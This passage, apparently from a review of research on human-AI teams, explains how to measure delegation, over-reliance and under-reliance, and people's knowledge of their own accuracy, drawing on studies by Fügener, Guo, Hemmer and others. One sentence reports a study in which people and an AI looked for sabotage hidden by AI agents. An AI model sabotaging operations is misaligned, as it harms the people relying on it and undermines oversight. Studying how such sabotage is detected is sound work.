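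Fok and Weld prefer strategy grading, and they are clearly right about judging a single choice. Over many items, though, much of the luck averages out, and people with better strategies tend to have better outcomes. Outcome scores are therefore a reasonable way to compare people who worked on the same items with the same AI. They become misleading when researchers treat 100% as the standard a sensible person should have met. Like strategy grading, the rational benchmark from decision theory judges people by the information they had.

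### The photograph experiment

In their first study, Fügener and colleagues randomly assigned 449 people to three groups. One group of 154 people could delegate to the model. Another 149 people labelled all 100 photographs alone. The other 146 also labelled every photograph, and the researchers later used their answers to simulate the model delegating to people.

People alone scored 71.7%, the model 77% and the hindsight oracle 89.9%. These scores imply that, out of every 100 photographs, the person and the model would on average both have been right on about 59, only the person on 13, only the model on 18, and neither on 10.

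The researchers measured each photograph's difficulty by the share of people working alone who labelled it correctly, and compared this with how often people who could delegate the photograph did so. Among the 59 easier photographs, which at least 70% of people got right, people delegated about 5 percentage points more often for each 10-point drop in the success rate. Difficulty explained 53% of the variation in delegation rates among these photographs.

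Among the 41 harder photographs, the relationship between difficulty and delegation disappeared (slope 0.03, standard error 0.10), and difficulty explained 0.2% of the variation in delegation rates. People delegated these photographs a little under a fifth of the time on average, whether most people could label them correctly or hardly anyone could. If everyone had delegated exactly the photographs they would have got wrong, a photograph that only 20% of people could label correctly would have had a delegation rate of 80%.

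The results for both sets of photographs together imply that people delegated only about one photograph in eight. At that rate, random delegation would average about 72% and the hindsight oracle about 84%, so people's score of 74.0% is roughly 15% of the way from random to oracle. This estimate is rough because the solo answers came from different people and the gain from delegation was not statistically reliable. But it suggests that people both delegated too little to come near the maximum of 89.9% and chose poorly which photographs to delegate.

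The simulation in which the model delegated shows that the hindsight oracle's lead did not come mainly from luck. The model handed a photograph to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This rule used only information available in advance, and it reached 87.0% accuracy, achieving more than three-quarters of the possible gain over the model alone. The exact cut-off mattered little, since any value between 65% and 81% gave an accuracy above 84%. Only 3 of the 146 people would have made the result less accurate than the model alone.

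However, the people who delegated could not see the model's estimates, so they had to rely on their own sense of which photographs were hard. Fügener and colleagues did not ask them how confident they were. The study therefore can't show how well they could have delegated with what they knew, or whether they knew which answers were likely to be wrong and failed to act on that knowledge. The researchers collected certainty ratings in a second study, and the results suggest that poor self-knowledge was the main cause of poor delegation.

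## Splitting team error into delegation errors and execution errors

A team's error is a delegation error if the other party would have answered the item correctly, and an execution error if neither party could have. In the 100-item example, the team makes 21 errors. Eleven are delegation errors, because the person handed over 3 questions that only they would have answered correctly and kept 8 that only the AI would have answered correctly. The other 10 are execution errors, which no division of the work could have prevented.

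This count assumes that the person does as well on the items they keep as they would alone. Alone, they would get 39 of those 50 items right. Suppose they get only 37 right in the team, perhaps because deciding whether to delegate takes some of their attention. The team's score falls to 77 and its errors rise to 23. The two new errors are an execution loss, because the person would have got these items right alone.

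Detecting an execution loss takes a lot of data because researchers have to compare the answers people gave in the team with their solo answers from another session, and people are inconsistent. If someone changes one answer in ten at random, about 5 of the 50 kept answers will differ, and the change in their score will have a standard deviation of a little over 2. A drop from 39 to 37 could easily be noise for one person, though the same average drop across a large group would not be. Execution can also improve. If delegating left the person more time and they got 41 of the kept items right, the team would score 81 and beat the AI without any improvement in delegation.

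### Errors with two causes

The person wrongly kept 8 items and failed at them. Either better delegation or more skill would have prevented these errors. Perfect delegation would remove 11 of the 21 errors. Training that made the person right on everything they kept would also remove 11, the same 8 plus the 3 kept items that neither party could do. Together the two remedies would remove 14 errors, because the 8 count toward both. A statement such as "half of the errors came from poor delegation" therefore means little until researchers say how they count.

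A simple convention is to classify errors by each party's solo answers. An error is a delegation error if the party that did the item would have been wrong alone and the other would have been right. Every other error is an execution error. This convention counts all 8 doubtful items as delegation errors, which suits a study of delegation but makes the person's lack of skill look less important.

Under the same convention, the two slips seem better treated as execution errors, because the person had no reason to hand over items they could do. If the AI would have got those items right, handing them over would have avoided the errors, and a researcher who considered only that would count 13 delegation errors instead of 11.

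Researchers who don't have each person's solo answer can use a comparison group to separate the two kinds of error in a similar way. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) counted a case as over-reliance only when reviewers with AI help followed a wrong recommendation on a legal requirement that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. This leaves out mistakes that people would probably have made anyway. Over-reliance affected few cases for each requirement, and the assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes.

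### Errors in seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) includes the counts needed to sort errors in seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final diagnosis. The table sorts the wrong final diagnoses by who was right at first. Because these are studies of advice, "wrong party" means that the clinician ended with the wrong one of two conflicting answers.

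| Study | Final errors | Followed the wrong party | Both wrong at first | Both right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 352 | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 282 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Spinal X-rays | 34 | 41% | 12% | 47% |
| Gut bleeding risk | 1,140 | 64% | 32% | 5% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 881 | 47% | 52% | 1% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 683 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Colorectal lesions | 2,090 | 38% | 54% | 8% |

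The share of team errors due to delegation varies a lot between tasks. Better use of the AI could have prevented about three-quarters of the errors on knee scans, but only about two-fifths of those on heart tracings, where most errors occurred when the clinician and the AI were both wrong.

The spinal X-ray results are unusual because almost half of the errors came on images that both the orthopaedist and the AI had judged correctly. The same doctors corrected 10 of the 14 diagnoses that both they and the AI had got wrong. Their final accuracy was 88%, compared with 79% for the doctors alone and 78% for the AI, so the second look helped overall. With only seven doctors, these results may not be typical.

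Such changes of mind complicate the rule that a team beats the AI when its correct overrides outnumber its wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues derive a version that allows for them. In terms of counts, the team beats the AI if

correct overrides + rescued items > wrong overrides + spoiled items,

where a rescued item is one that both parties first got wrong and the team got right, and a spoiled item is the reverse. For the spinal X-rays, this is 45 + 10 against 9 + 16.

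In four of the studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team was less accurate than the AI. Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the teams fell short because the clinicians rejected most of the AI's useful advice. When only the AI was right at first, the clinicians switched to its answer 16% to 41% of the time. When only the clinician was right at first, they kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time, so they were still correcting the AI's errors. Campagner and colleagues explain the shortfall differently, as a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

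### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Counting delegation errors does not show whether someone delegated too little or delegated the wrong items. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman (2024) separate these problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat the task as a choice between a human's recommendation and an AI's. The person choosing may also have made the human recommendation.

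They measure how much someone uses the AI by the reliance level, the share of disputed items on which the person goes with the AI. In the running example, the person went with the AI on 15 of the 30 disputed items, so the reliance level is 50%. They then compare the team's score with three other scores.

| Score | How an ideal decision-maker would reach it | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow the party that is better overall | 80 |
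| Rational benchmark | Follow the party more likely to be right on each item | 90 |
| Constrained benchmark | Do the same, but at the person's own reliance level | 85 |
| Observed score | | 79 |

An ideal decision-maker who could give only 15 disputed items to the AI would pick 15 of the 20 that only the AI gets right. They would keep the other 5, which they would get wrong, and the 10 that only the person gets right. The constrained benchmark is therefore 60 + 15 + 10 = 85.

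The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that a team could gain from choosing well, here 10 points. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of it:

reliance loss = (90 − 85) / 10 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (85 − 79) / 10 = 0.6.

The losses add up to more than 1 because the team did worse than the baseline.

Reliance loss and discrimination loss together account for the same 11 items as the count of delegation errors. The person wrongly handed over 3 items in place of 3 that they should have handed over. Each swap lost two correct answers, so discrimination loss is 6. The other 5 wrongly kept items come from relying on the AI too little, so reliance loss is 5. On a two-choice task with a hindsight benchmark, reliance loss in points is always the difference between the counts of the two kinds of delegation error, and discrimination loss is twice the smaller count.

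A different benchmark can completely change the diagnosis. If the ideal decision-maker sees only the person's four confidence ratings, the benchmark falls to 81. Given those ratings, the person made the best possible choice for someone delegating half of the items, so the constrained benchmark is 79. The discrimination loss is therefore zero, and the entire 2-point shortfall comes from delegating too little. The possible gain over the baseline is only 1 point, so the reliance loss is 2.0 on the relative scale. Losses are clearer in points when the possible gain is this small.

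Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs so that researchers can give serious errors more weight. If the 3 items wrongly handed over were missed tumours, each ten times as serious as one of the 8 wrongly kept items, they would account for 30 of the 38 units of loss. Measuring payoffs also avoids criticising people for choices that hardly matter. If neither recommendation contains any useful information, every reliance level gives the same expected result, so an "inappropriate" level does no harm.

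### Estimating the benchmark

In principle, the rational benchmark is a foresight oracle. Estimating it is easy when people face only a few distinguishable situations, such as four confidence ratings.

Every hotel review or photograph is different. An algorithm that treats each one as a separate situation will overfit by treating whoever was right about that item, even by luck, as always right in that situation. The benchmark is then based on choices made with hindsight. Guo and colleagues use the result as an upper bound.

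For a lower bound, the researchers group similar items with a standard clustering method and let the ideal decision-maker choose one party for each group. Grouping discards information, so the best score based on groups cannot exceed the true benchmark. Very small groups would bring the overfitting back, so the researchers choose between the parties on one part of the data and score those choices on another. They look for a number of groups that raises the score without a large gap between the scores on the two parts. They also repeat the calculations on random resamples of the data to estimate uncertainty.

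The choice of bound affects the split between the two losses as well as their total. In the earlier example, the person and the AI both guess on two-choice questions, and the hindsight score is 75%. If the person follows the AI on a random half of the disputed questions, the team scores 50% on average, the same as either party alone. Because each party is right on half of the disputed questions, the constrained benchmark is also 75%. The analysis would show no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 1.0, although the person had no way to tell which guesses were right. A large discrimination loss is therefore convincing only if it remains when researchers use the lower bound.

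### Three experiments re-examined

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. They used the upper bound for the main results, then repeated the analysis with grouped items and reported the same conclusions.

The first was Lai and Tan's 2019 study, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with different amounts of help from an AI. Lai and Tan concluded that more information from the AI led to better decisions and more trust, which they measured by how often people accepted its predictions. In the reanalysis, the AI alone beat the people it advised in nearly every condition. It also beat the constrained benchmark, so people who followed the AI as rarely as these did could not have matched it even by choosing perfectly when to follow it. The full benchmark was barely higher than the AI's score, because human judgement added little. Guo and colleagues conclude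 that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

Guo and colleagues also found that people who saw a heatmap of the words that influenced the AI had about the same reliance loss as people who were told its overall accuracy, but a larger discrimination loss. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was the better judge. The figure was the same for every review, so it could not have shown this by itself, but it may have helped people weigh the AI against their own confidence, which did vary.

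The second reanalysis is the most informative. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI scored higher than either did alone, but adding explanations of the AI's answers did not raise scores overall. The explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong, so the researchers suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance.

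In every condition, people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little, since the constrained benchmark was almost as high as the full one. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so lowering people's overall trust would have recovered little of it. The teams also achieved only a small part of the possible gain, which was not apparent from the finding of complementary performance.

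Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the contrast. Luck in the upper bound tends to raise discrimination loss, although the grouped analysis gave the same ranking. Also, when questions have several options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. The final answer is then wrong whichever one the person follows, so the reliance level can vary over some range without changing accuracy. Still, the data provide little evidence that too much trust was the main problem.

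In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss among those who answered first, which suggests that committing to an answer brought people closer to the right level of reliance without helping them choose the right cases. This is the least secure of the three results because in the appendix, where Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with grouped items, they describe the opposite effect on reliance loss.

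### Why item-by-item definitions can contradict each other

Guo and colleagues developed their framework partly because the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance can give conflicting answers. If a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, this suggests under-reliance, meaning that the person should have followed the AI more. But in several studies of such teams, researchers who examined individual decisions found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance.

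The running example shows the same conflict. The person gave the AI 15 disputed items when the best number was 20, so they relied on it too little. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which tested a language model's written analyses as a decision aid, calculates over-reliance and under-reliance rates under the traditional view, which ignores the first answer. By that method, the person in the example has an over-reliance rate of 65% and an under-reliance rate of 10% (8 of the AI's 80 correct answers), so they seem to trust the AI far too much.

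RAIR and RSR count only disputed items, which leaves out errors that neither party could have avoided. They still measure outcomes instead of strategies, which Fok and Weld object to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that a definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide.

Comparing rates with different denominators can also mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, under-reliance occurred in 3.9% of the cases where the AI had an opportunity to help, and over-reliance occurred in 1.7% of the cases where people were right at first. The study recommends concentrating on under-reliance, but over-reliance caused more errors if people were right at first more than about 2.3 times as often as the AI had an opportunity to help.

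### Complementarity potential

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, divide the possible improvement in a different way. They start from the better party's errors, which they call the complementarity potential. In the running example this is 20, the number of errors the AI makes alone. The potential has two parts:

- The inherent part consists of errors that the other party would not have made. The person would have got 10 of these items right.
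- The collaborative part consists of errors that both parties would have made alone, and only a new answer could correct them. There are 10 of these as well.

The inherent part equals the gap between baseline and benchmark in Guo and colleagues' framework if the benchmark is set with hindsight. That framework doesn't include the collaborative part, because it lets people choose between two answers but not produce a third. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) makes a related distinction between gains across items, where each item goes to the human or the model, whichever is better at it, and gains within an item, where the human and the model both contribute to the answer.

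Hemmer and colleagues then measure the complementarity effect, the improvement that the team actually achieves over its better member. In the example it is 20 − 21 = −1, which is the sum of two parts. The inherent effect is +7, for the AI errors that the person avoided by keeping items they could do. The collaborative effect is −8, for the items that the person got wrong and the AI would have got right.

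The name "collaborative effect" is misleading here because the person never saw the AI's answers, and the −8 consists entirely of delegation errors. In a study with advice, the same figure would combine gains from items that neither the person nor the AI solved alone with losses from correct advice that people rejected. Gaining 8 items and losing 8 would give an effect of zero, so it is better to report the gains and losses separately.

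This approach also works for numerical estimates, where the final answer can lie between the person's and the AI's. In the first of two experiments, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The only difference between the groups was that one saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. In the second experiment, 144 people identified distorted photographs of objects with advice from one of two AI models. Both models were wrong on 27% of the images, but the researchers had trained one of them to do well on images that people find hard. The table gives average errors in dollars for the houses and in percentage points for the images.

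| | Houses, no photograph | Houses, photograph | Images, ordinary AI | Images, complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total potential | $163,080 | $163,080 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 | 3.7 | 22.0 |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 | −1.8 | −9.9 |
| Total effect | $2,985 | $15,071 | 1.9 | 12.1 |

The photographs increased how much people could add, and people also achieved a larger share of this inherent potential, 45% compared with 34% without photographs. If the share had stayed at 34%, the inherent effect would have grown by about $6,400 instead of $13,400, so roughly half of the increase came from better use of the potential.

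The complementary AI had a larger effect, probably because many of its mistakes were on images that people found easy. But the loss from not following correct advice also grew, from about 2 to 10 points. People had more opportunities to make this mistake, since only the AI was right on about 28% of the images instead of 10%. Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 images so that the two models would be equally accurate, which made the complementary AI look better than it was. On the full test set, it was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary AI 27%.

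### How shared information limits the gain

Two mathematical models from 2026 are about why the possible gain is sometimes small. In both, a person and an AI have partly overlapping evidence, for example because they read the same patient record. A person who overlooks the overlap may treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and count the same evidence twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

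In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a team with little overlap outperforms both members until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, because the harm from misusing its advice exceeds the small benefit. The range of AI ability in which the team does best narrows as overlap increases. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) also accounts for how aware people are of the overlap and how much they trust the AI, and shows that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate. In this model, advice would never make a perfectly rational person do worse, so any such harm comes from how people combine the evidence.

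The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* may have made this kind of mistake. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%, and when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%. Agreement is often a useful clue, but less so when the systems tend to make the same errors. People who give agreement too much weight will follow the AI on the wrong items, which would appear mainly as discrimination loss.

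### Which remedy each loss points to

A large reliance loss suggests that people have the wrong general idea of the AI's ability. Guo and colleagues recommend telling them how accurate it is on new cases and checking that they have understood. This may help less than the size of the loss implies. In the running example, the reliance loss is 5 points, but only someone with perfect judgement would gain all 5 by delegating more. Handing over 5 more disputed items at random would gain a third of a point on average, because the AI was right on 8 of the 15 the person had kept and the person was right on 7. If the person became more willing to delegate but could tell the items apart only as well as before (the same d′), the team would score about 80.5, a gain of 1.5.

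Reducing discrimination loss requires information that differs from item to item. For example, telling people that an AI often fails on blurred images might help them find its errors, but telling them that it is right 80% of the time does not. Guo and colleagues note that their framework does not show whether people misjudged the AI's chance of being right or their own. People who misjudge themselves need feedback on their answers. For people who have the necessary information but do not use it, the researchers suggest better incentives or an interface that makes them stop and think.

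The types of error can show what to teach. Xu and colleagues found that people were better at noticing social engineering, such as attempts to win someone's trust, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. When looking for sabotage by AI agents, people recognised patterns familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. A person who knew this could delegate by type of case instead of judging every item from scratch.

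Explanations can also direct attention to what people have missed. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much a piece of information could improve on the decisions people already make. If an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from it, the information is useless or people already use it. A large gain means that people are overlooking something. The paper uses this measure to adapt SHAP, a standard method for showing how each feature of an item affected an AI's prediction, so that it highlights features carrying information that people's own judgements lack.

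In an online experiment, people's errors fell more, relative to working without AI, when they saw the new explanation alongside the standard one than when they saw the standard one alone. This supports explaining what people overlook instead of everything the AI used. The experiment does not show whether discrimination loss fell, because people might also have improved by following the AI more often. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, points out that the measure covers only information researchers have recorded and shows what an ideal decision-maker could gain from it, which may be much more than real people would gain.

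Execution errors need different remedies from delegation errors. If people do worse on the items they keep than they would working alone, the cause may be interruptions, time pressure or an awkward interface. If neither the person nor the AI can do an item, teaching people to delegate will not help, and the team needs a better AI, more training or a third opinion. Teams that are better at the task are not always better at using the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, middling teams balanced over-reliance and under-reliance best, while one strong team used the AI too little and one weak team used it too much.

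If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, even perfect delegation would gain little, and full automation may be sensible where law and safety allow it. The alternative is to change the team so that its members make different errors. Hemmer and colleagues did this by giving people photographs or training an AI on what people find hard. Prompting a model to make different errors may not be enough. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts designed to make models err on forecasting questions where people do not, and the prompts had limited effect.

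## Measuring whether people know when they are right

A large discrimination loss does not show whether someone misjudged the AI or themselves. Psychologists study self-judgement as metacognition, usually by asking people how confident they are in each answer and comparing their ratings with whether the answers were correct. Fügener and colleagues call the ability to judge one's own answers metaknowledge, and consider it more important for a delegator than knowing how good the AI is.

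### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how people tell two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is unclear. Suppose someone has to pick out the fakes from a set of hotel reviews. Each review seems more or less suspicious to them, and the theory represents that impression as a number. Fake reviews tend to produce higher numbers than genuine ones, but the ranges overlap. The person sets a cut-off, known as the criterion, and labels every review above it as fake.

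Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, explain the standard model, in which the impressions from each kind of review follow a normal curve and the two curves have the same spread. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the hit rate H (the share of fake reviews that the person labels fake) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of genuine reviews that the person labels fake):

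d′ = z(H) − z(F).

As before, z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The same two rates give the position of the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A suspicious reader might label 84% of fake reviews and 50% of genuine ones as fake, while a trusting reader might label 50% of fake reviews and 16% of genuine ones that way. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. Only their criteria differ, at about −0.5 for the suspicious reader and 0.5 for the trusting one.

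### Recognising one's own correct answers

Psychologists call judging the item the type-1 task and judging whether one's own answer is correct the type-2 task. In the type-2 task, a hit is feeling sure about a correct answer, and a false alarm is feeling sure about a wrong one.

Researchers can apply this to delegation by assuming that a person who keeps an item instead of delegating it thinks they are right. This table shows the result for the 100-item example.

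| | Kept | Delegated | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person would be right alone | 39 | 31 | 56% |
| Person would be wrong alone | 11 | 19 | 37% |

The type-2 sensitivity is z(0.56) − z(0.37), or about 0.48. The person was only modestly more likely to keep items they could do than items they could not. This figure covers all 100 items and does not take the AI into account, unlike the d′ for judging advice, which covers only disputed items.

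Maniscalco and Lau point out that on two-choice questions, people should always consider their chosen answer more likely right than wrong, since otherwise they would have chosen the other one. A person who keeps an item must therefore consider the answer likely enough to be right, and each person decides how likely is enough.

The figure of 0.48 also assumes that type-2 impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, which is probably false. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that type-2 impressions cannot follow such curves if type-1 impressions do. The estimate can therefore change when people become more or less willing to say they are sure, even if their self-knowledge stays the same. With the four confidence ratings in the running example, sensitivity is 0.64 if the person delegates only the items rated "guessing", 0.48 if they also delegate those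 rated "unsure", and 0.59 if they keep only the items they are certain about. With so few items, these differences could also be noise.

Fleming and Lau object to simple correlations between confidence and accuracy for a similar reason. A shy person who reports low confidence on almost every item will show a weak correlation, even if they know which answers are right.

A better choice is the area under the type-2 curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every correct answer is rated above every wrong one. The ratings in the example give 0.64. The measure does not assume normal distributions, and in theory it does not depend on how readily people report high confidence.

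### Allowing for skill

The area still depends on how good people are at the task. Someone who guesses every answer can't know which guesses were lucky, so their area is 0.5. When people have some evidence, their mistakes tend to come from weak impressions that fell just on the wrong side of the criterion, which also leave them with low confidence. The stronger the evidence is overall, the larger the gap in confidence between correct answers and mistakes.

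Under the standard model, a person who makes full use of their evidence when rating confidence would have an area of about 0.67 if they are right on 70% of two-choice questions, and about 0.86 if they are right on 90%. Comparing raw scores would therefore make experts seem better than beginners at knowing when they are right, even when their insight is equal.

Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed a correction called meta-d′ in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. Researchers first calculate d′ from the person's answers. They then calculate meta-d′, which is the d′ that would produce the same pattern of confidence if the person were an ideal observer, using all the available evidence to judge their own answers. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the person's metacognitive efficiency.

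In the example, 70% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of 1.05, assuming that the person has no preference for either answer. An ideal observer with that d′ who kept half of the items would keep about 40 that they would get right and 10 that they would get wrong. The person kept 39 and 11. An ideal observer would produce that result with a d′ of only 0.80, so

meta-d′ / d′ = 0.80 / 1.05 = 0.76.

Fleming and Lau would read this as 76% efficiency, meaning that the person lost about a quarter of the evidence behind their answers when judging them. But if the person had kept one more correct item and one fewer wrong one, the ratio would have been 0.95, and the opposite swap would have made it 0.57. A hundred items are therefore far too few to say much about this person.

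### How well the correction works

In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on large datasets from two-choice perception tasks. Every measure not corrected for skill rose steeply when the task became easier. Meta-d′, for example, rose by about 2.5 standard deviations on average between the hardest and easiest conditions. The ratio meta-d′/d′ fell by about 0.2, so it corrects slightly too much. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing overcorrected by about 0.6, so Rahnev advises against using differences to correct for skill.

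Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analyzed data from 6,912 people and found that none of the measures then in use was independent of task performance. Rahnev agrees that no measure is perfect but found none clearly better than the ratio.

The reliability of these measures depends heavily on the number of trials. Rahnev calculated each measure separately from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, and the average correlation between the two results was 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. Results from different days agreed much less. Among 70 people tested on six days, the reliability of the ratio was 0.23 with 100 trials a day and 0.42 with 400, but the reliability of people's average confidence was above 0.86 however many trials were used. A study can therefore use relatively few trials to find out who tends to be confident, but not who is good at telling right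 answers from wrong ones.

Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. The task should also be fairly easy, with a d′ above 1 (more than about 69% correct), because dividing by a small d′ makes the ratio unstable. Few delegation studies come close to meeting these recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues used 12 profiles per person. Fügener and colleagues used 100 photographs, but each had ten possible labels, and the usual form of meta-d′ works only for two. Delegation studies with fewer trials could still estimate a group's efficiency with *HMeta-d*, a multilevel version of the method.

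Mixing easy and hard items also inflates the scores, so psychologists prefer to hold difficulty constant. But a delegator needs to notice which items are hard, so holding difficulty constant in a delegation study would remove much of what the study is meant to measure. Rahnev therefore warns against reading every ratio below 1 as lost evidence or every ratio above 1 as extra evidence.

For most questions about delegation, raw sensitivity is more useful than the ratio, because the team's score depends on how well people separate the items they can do from those they can't, whatever that ability comes from. An expert whose self-knowledge comes entirely from being good at the task will delegate better than a beginner with perfect efficiency and little skill. The ratio is useful for testing whether training or a new interface improved self-knowledge itself.

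### Why people keep the wrong items

A person with perfect metaknowledge could allocate the items in the example as well as possible. If they kept the 70 items they would get right and delegated the other 30, the AI would get 20 of those right and the team would score 90, the same as the hindsight oracle. The person would not need to know anything about the AI, because delegating an item they would get wrong can't lower the score. Perfect knowledge of the AI's mistakes would work just as well. Someone who kept only the 20 items the AI would get wrong would get 10 of them right, for a team score of 80 + 10 = 90.

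Nobody has perfect metaknowledge, and without it the right criterion depends on the AI's accuracy. In the example, the person is right on 50% of the items rated "guessing", 70% of those rated "unsure", 72% of "fairly sure" and 84% of "certain". The AI's accuracy is assumed to be the same for every rating.

| AI's accuracy | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Keep everything |
| 50% to 70% | Delegate "guessing" |
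| 70% to 72% | Delegate "guessing" and "unsure" |
| 72% to 84% | Keep only "certain" |
| Above 84% | Delegate everything |

The person delegated the items rated "guessing" and "unsure", which would have been the best plan for an AI that was right about 71% of the time. The actual AI was right 80% of the time, so they should also have delegated the items they were fairly sure about. There are several possible reasons why they did not:

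- They may have thought they would get 85% of those items right, when the true figure was 72%.
- They may have judged themselves correctly but thought the AI was right only 70% of the time.
- They may have known both figures and kept the items anyway, perhaps because they liked doing them or disliked handing over control.

All three reasons lead to the same choices and the same type-2 sensitivity. To tell them apart, researchers need to ask people to estimate, for each item, both their own chance of being right and the AI's. Better information about the AI is needed only when people have a wrong belief about it, because the other two reasons leave the criterion in the wrong place even when that belief is correct.

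Moving the criterion would have gained this team only two of the 11 items by which it trailed the oracle. Gaining the other nine would require better sensitivity, or information about which items the AI gets wrong.

A person can also have excellent sensitivity and a very bad criterion. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who answers 60% of questions correctly and rates every correct answer as 90% likely to be right and every wrong one as 80% likely. If this person worked with an AI that was right on 70% of each kind of item, they would see no reason to delegate and would score 60%. Telling them to hand over everything they rated below 85% would raise the team's score to 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88%.

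A single criterion is not enough when the AI's accuracy varies. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones. Someone who labels 75% of either kind correctly should delegate the sharp photographs and keep the blurred ones, even though they are equally confident about both.

### Certainty ratings in the photograph experiment

Fügener and colleagues ran a second study to find out why people had delegated photographs so poorly in the first. They recruited 453 online workers and asked them to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group could delegate freely. A second group received advice to keep only the photographs they rated 4 and delegate the rest. For a third group, the system applied this rule automatically.

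The rule suited the workers' abilities. When members of the first group kept a photograph, they labelled it correctly 43% of the time at certainty level 1, 52% at level 2, 68% at level 3 and 87% at level 4. The model labelled 77% of all the photographs correctly, so on average people did better than the model only when they were most certain.

| Group | Photographs delegated | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
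| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The 1.9-point gain from explaining the rule was not significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse than the model alone.

The gain is smaller than expected from the certainty ratings. If people in the third group had kept two-thirds of the photographs and been right on 87% of them, and the model had been right on 77% of the rest, the team would have scored about 84%. One likely reason the team scored lower is that the photographs people found hard were also hard for the model. Some workers may also have reported full certainty to stop the system from taking a photograph away from them.

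Fügener and colleagues conclude that the main problem was poor metaknowledge, and they found no sign that people were reluctant to use the model. Delegation rates more than doubled when people learned the rule, and in every group people delegated more of the photographs they felt unsure about. But average certainty followed difficulty only for fairly easy photographs. In the group with free choice, difficulty explained 65% of the variation in average certainty among photographs that at least 70% of people could label, but 1% among the harder ones.

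This is good evidence that people did not recognise which photographs were hard for people in general, but it is less direct evidence about each person's self-knowledge. Someone who keeps spaniels may know that they can identify a breed that most people can't, and averaging over all workers would partly hide this. The ratings were also quite informative, since accuracy rose from 43% to 87% across the four levels. A type-2 analysis of each worker's own answers would show how informative they were, but it would need solo answers for the photographs the workers delegated.

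Feedback did not help in a later experiment with 289 workers. Half of them saw their own answer, the model's answer and the correct answer after every photograph. These workers delegated 12.4% of the photographs and had an accuracy of 54.4%, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% for those without feedback. Workers' certainty still followed difficulty only for the easier photographs. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than in the earlier studies, and Fügener and colleagues link this to a general decline in the quality of online work during the pandemic. Workers who paid little attention to the photographs may have paid little attention to the feedback too, so this experiment is a weak test of whether people can learn to delegate better.

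### Overestimating oneself

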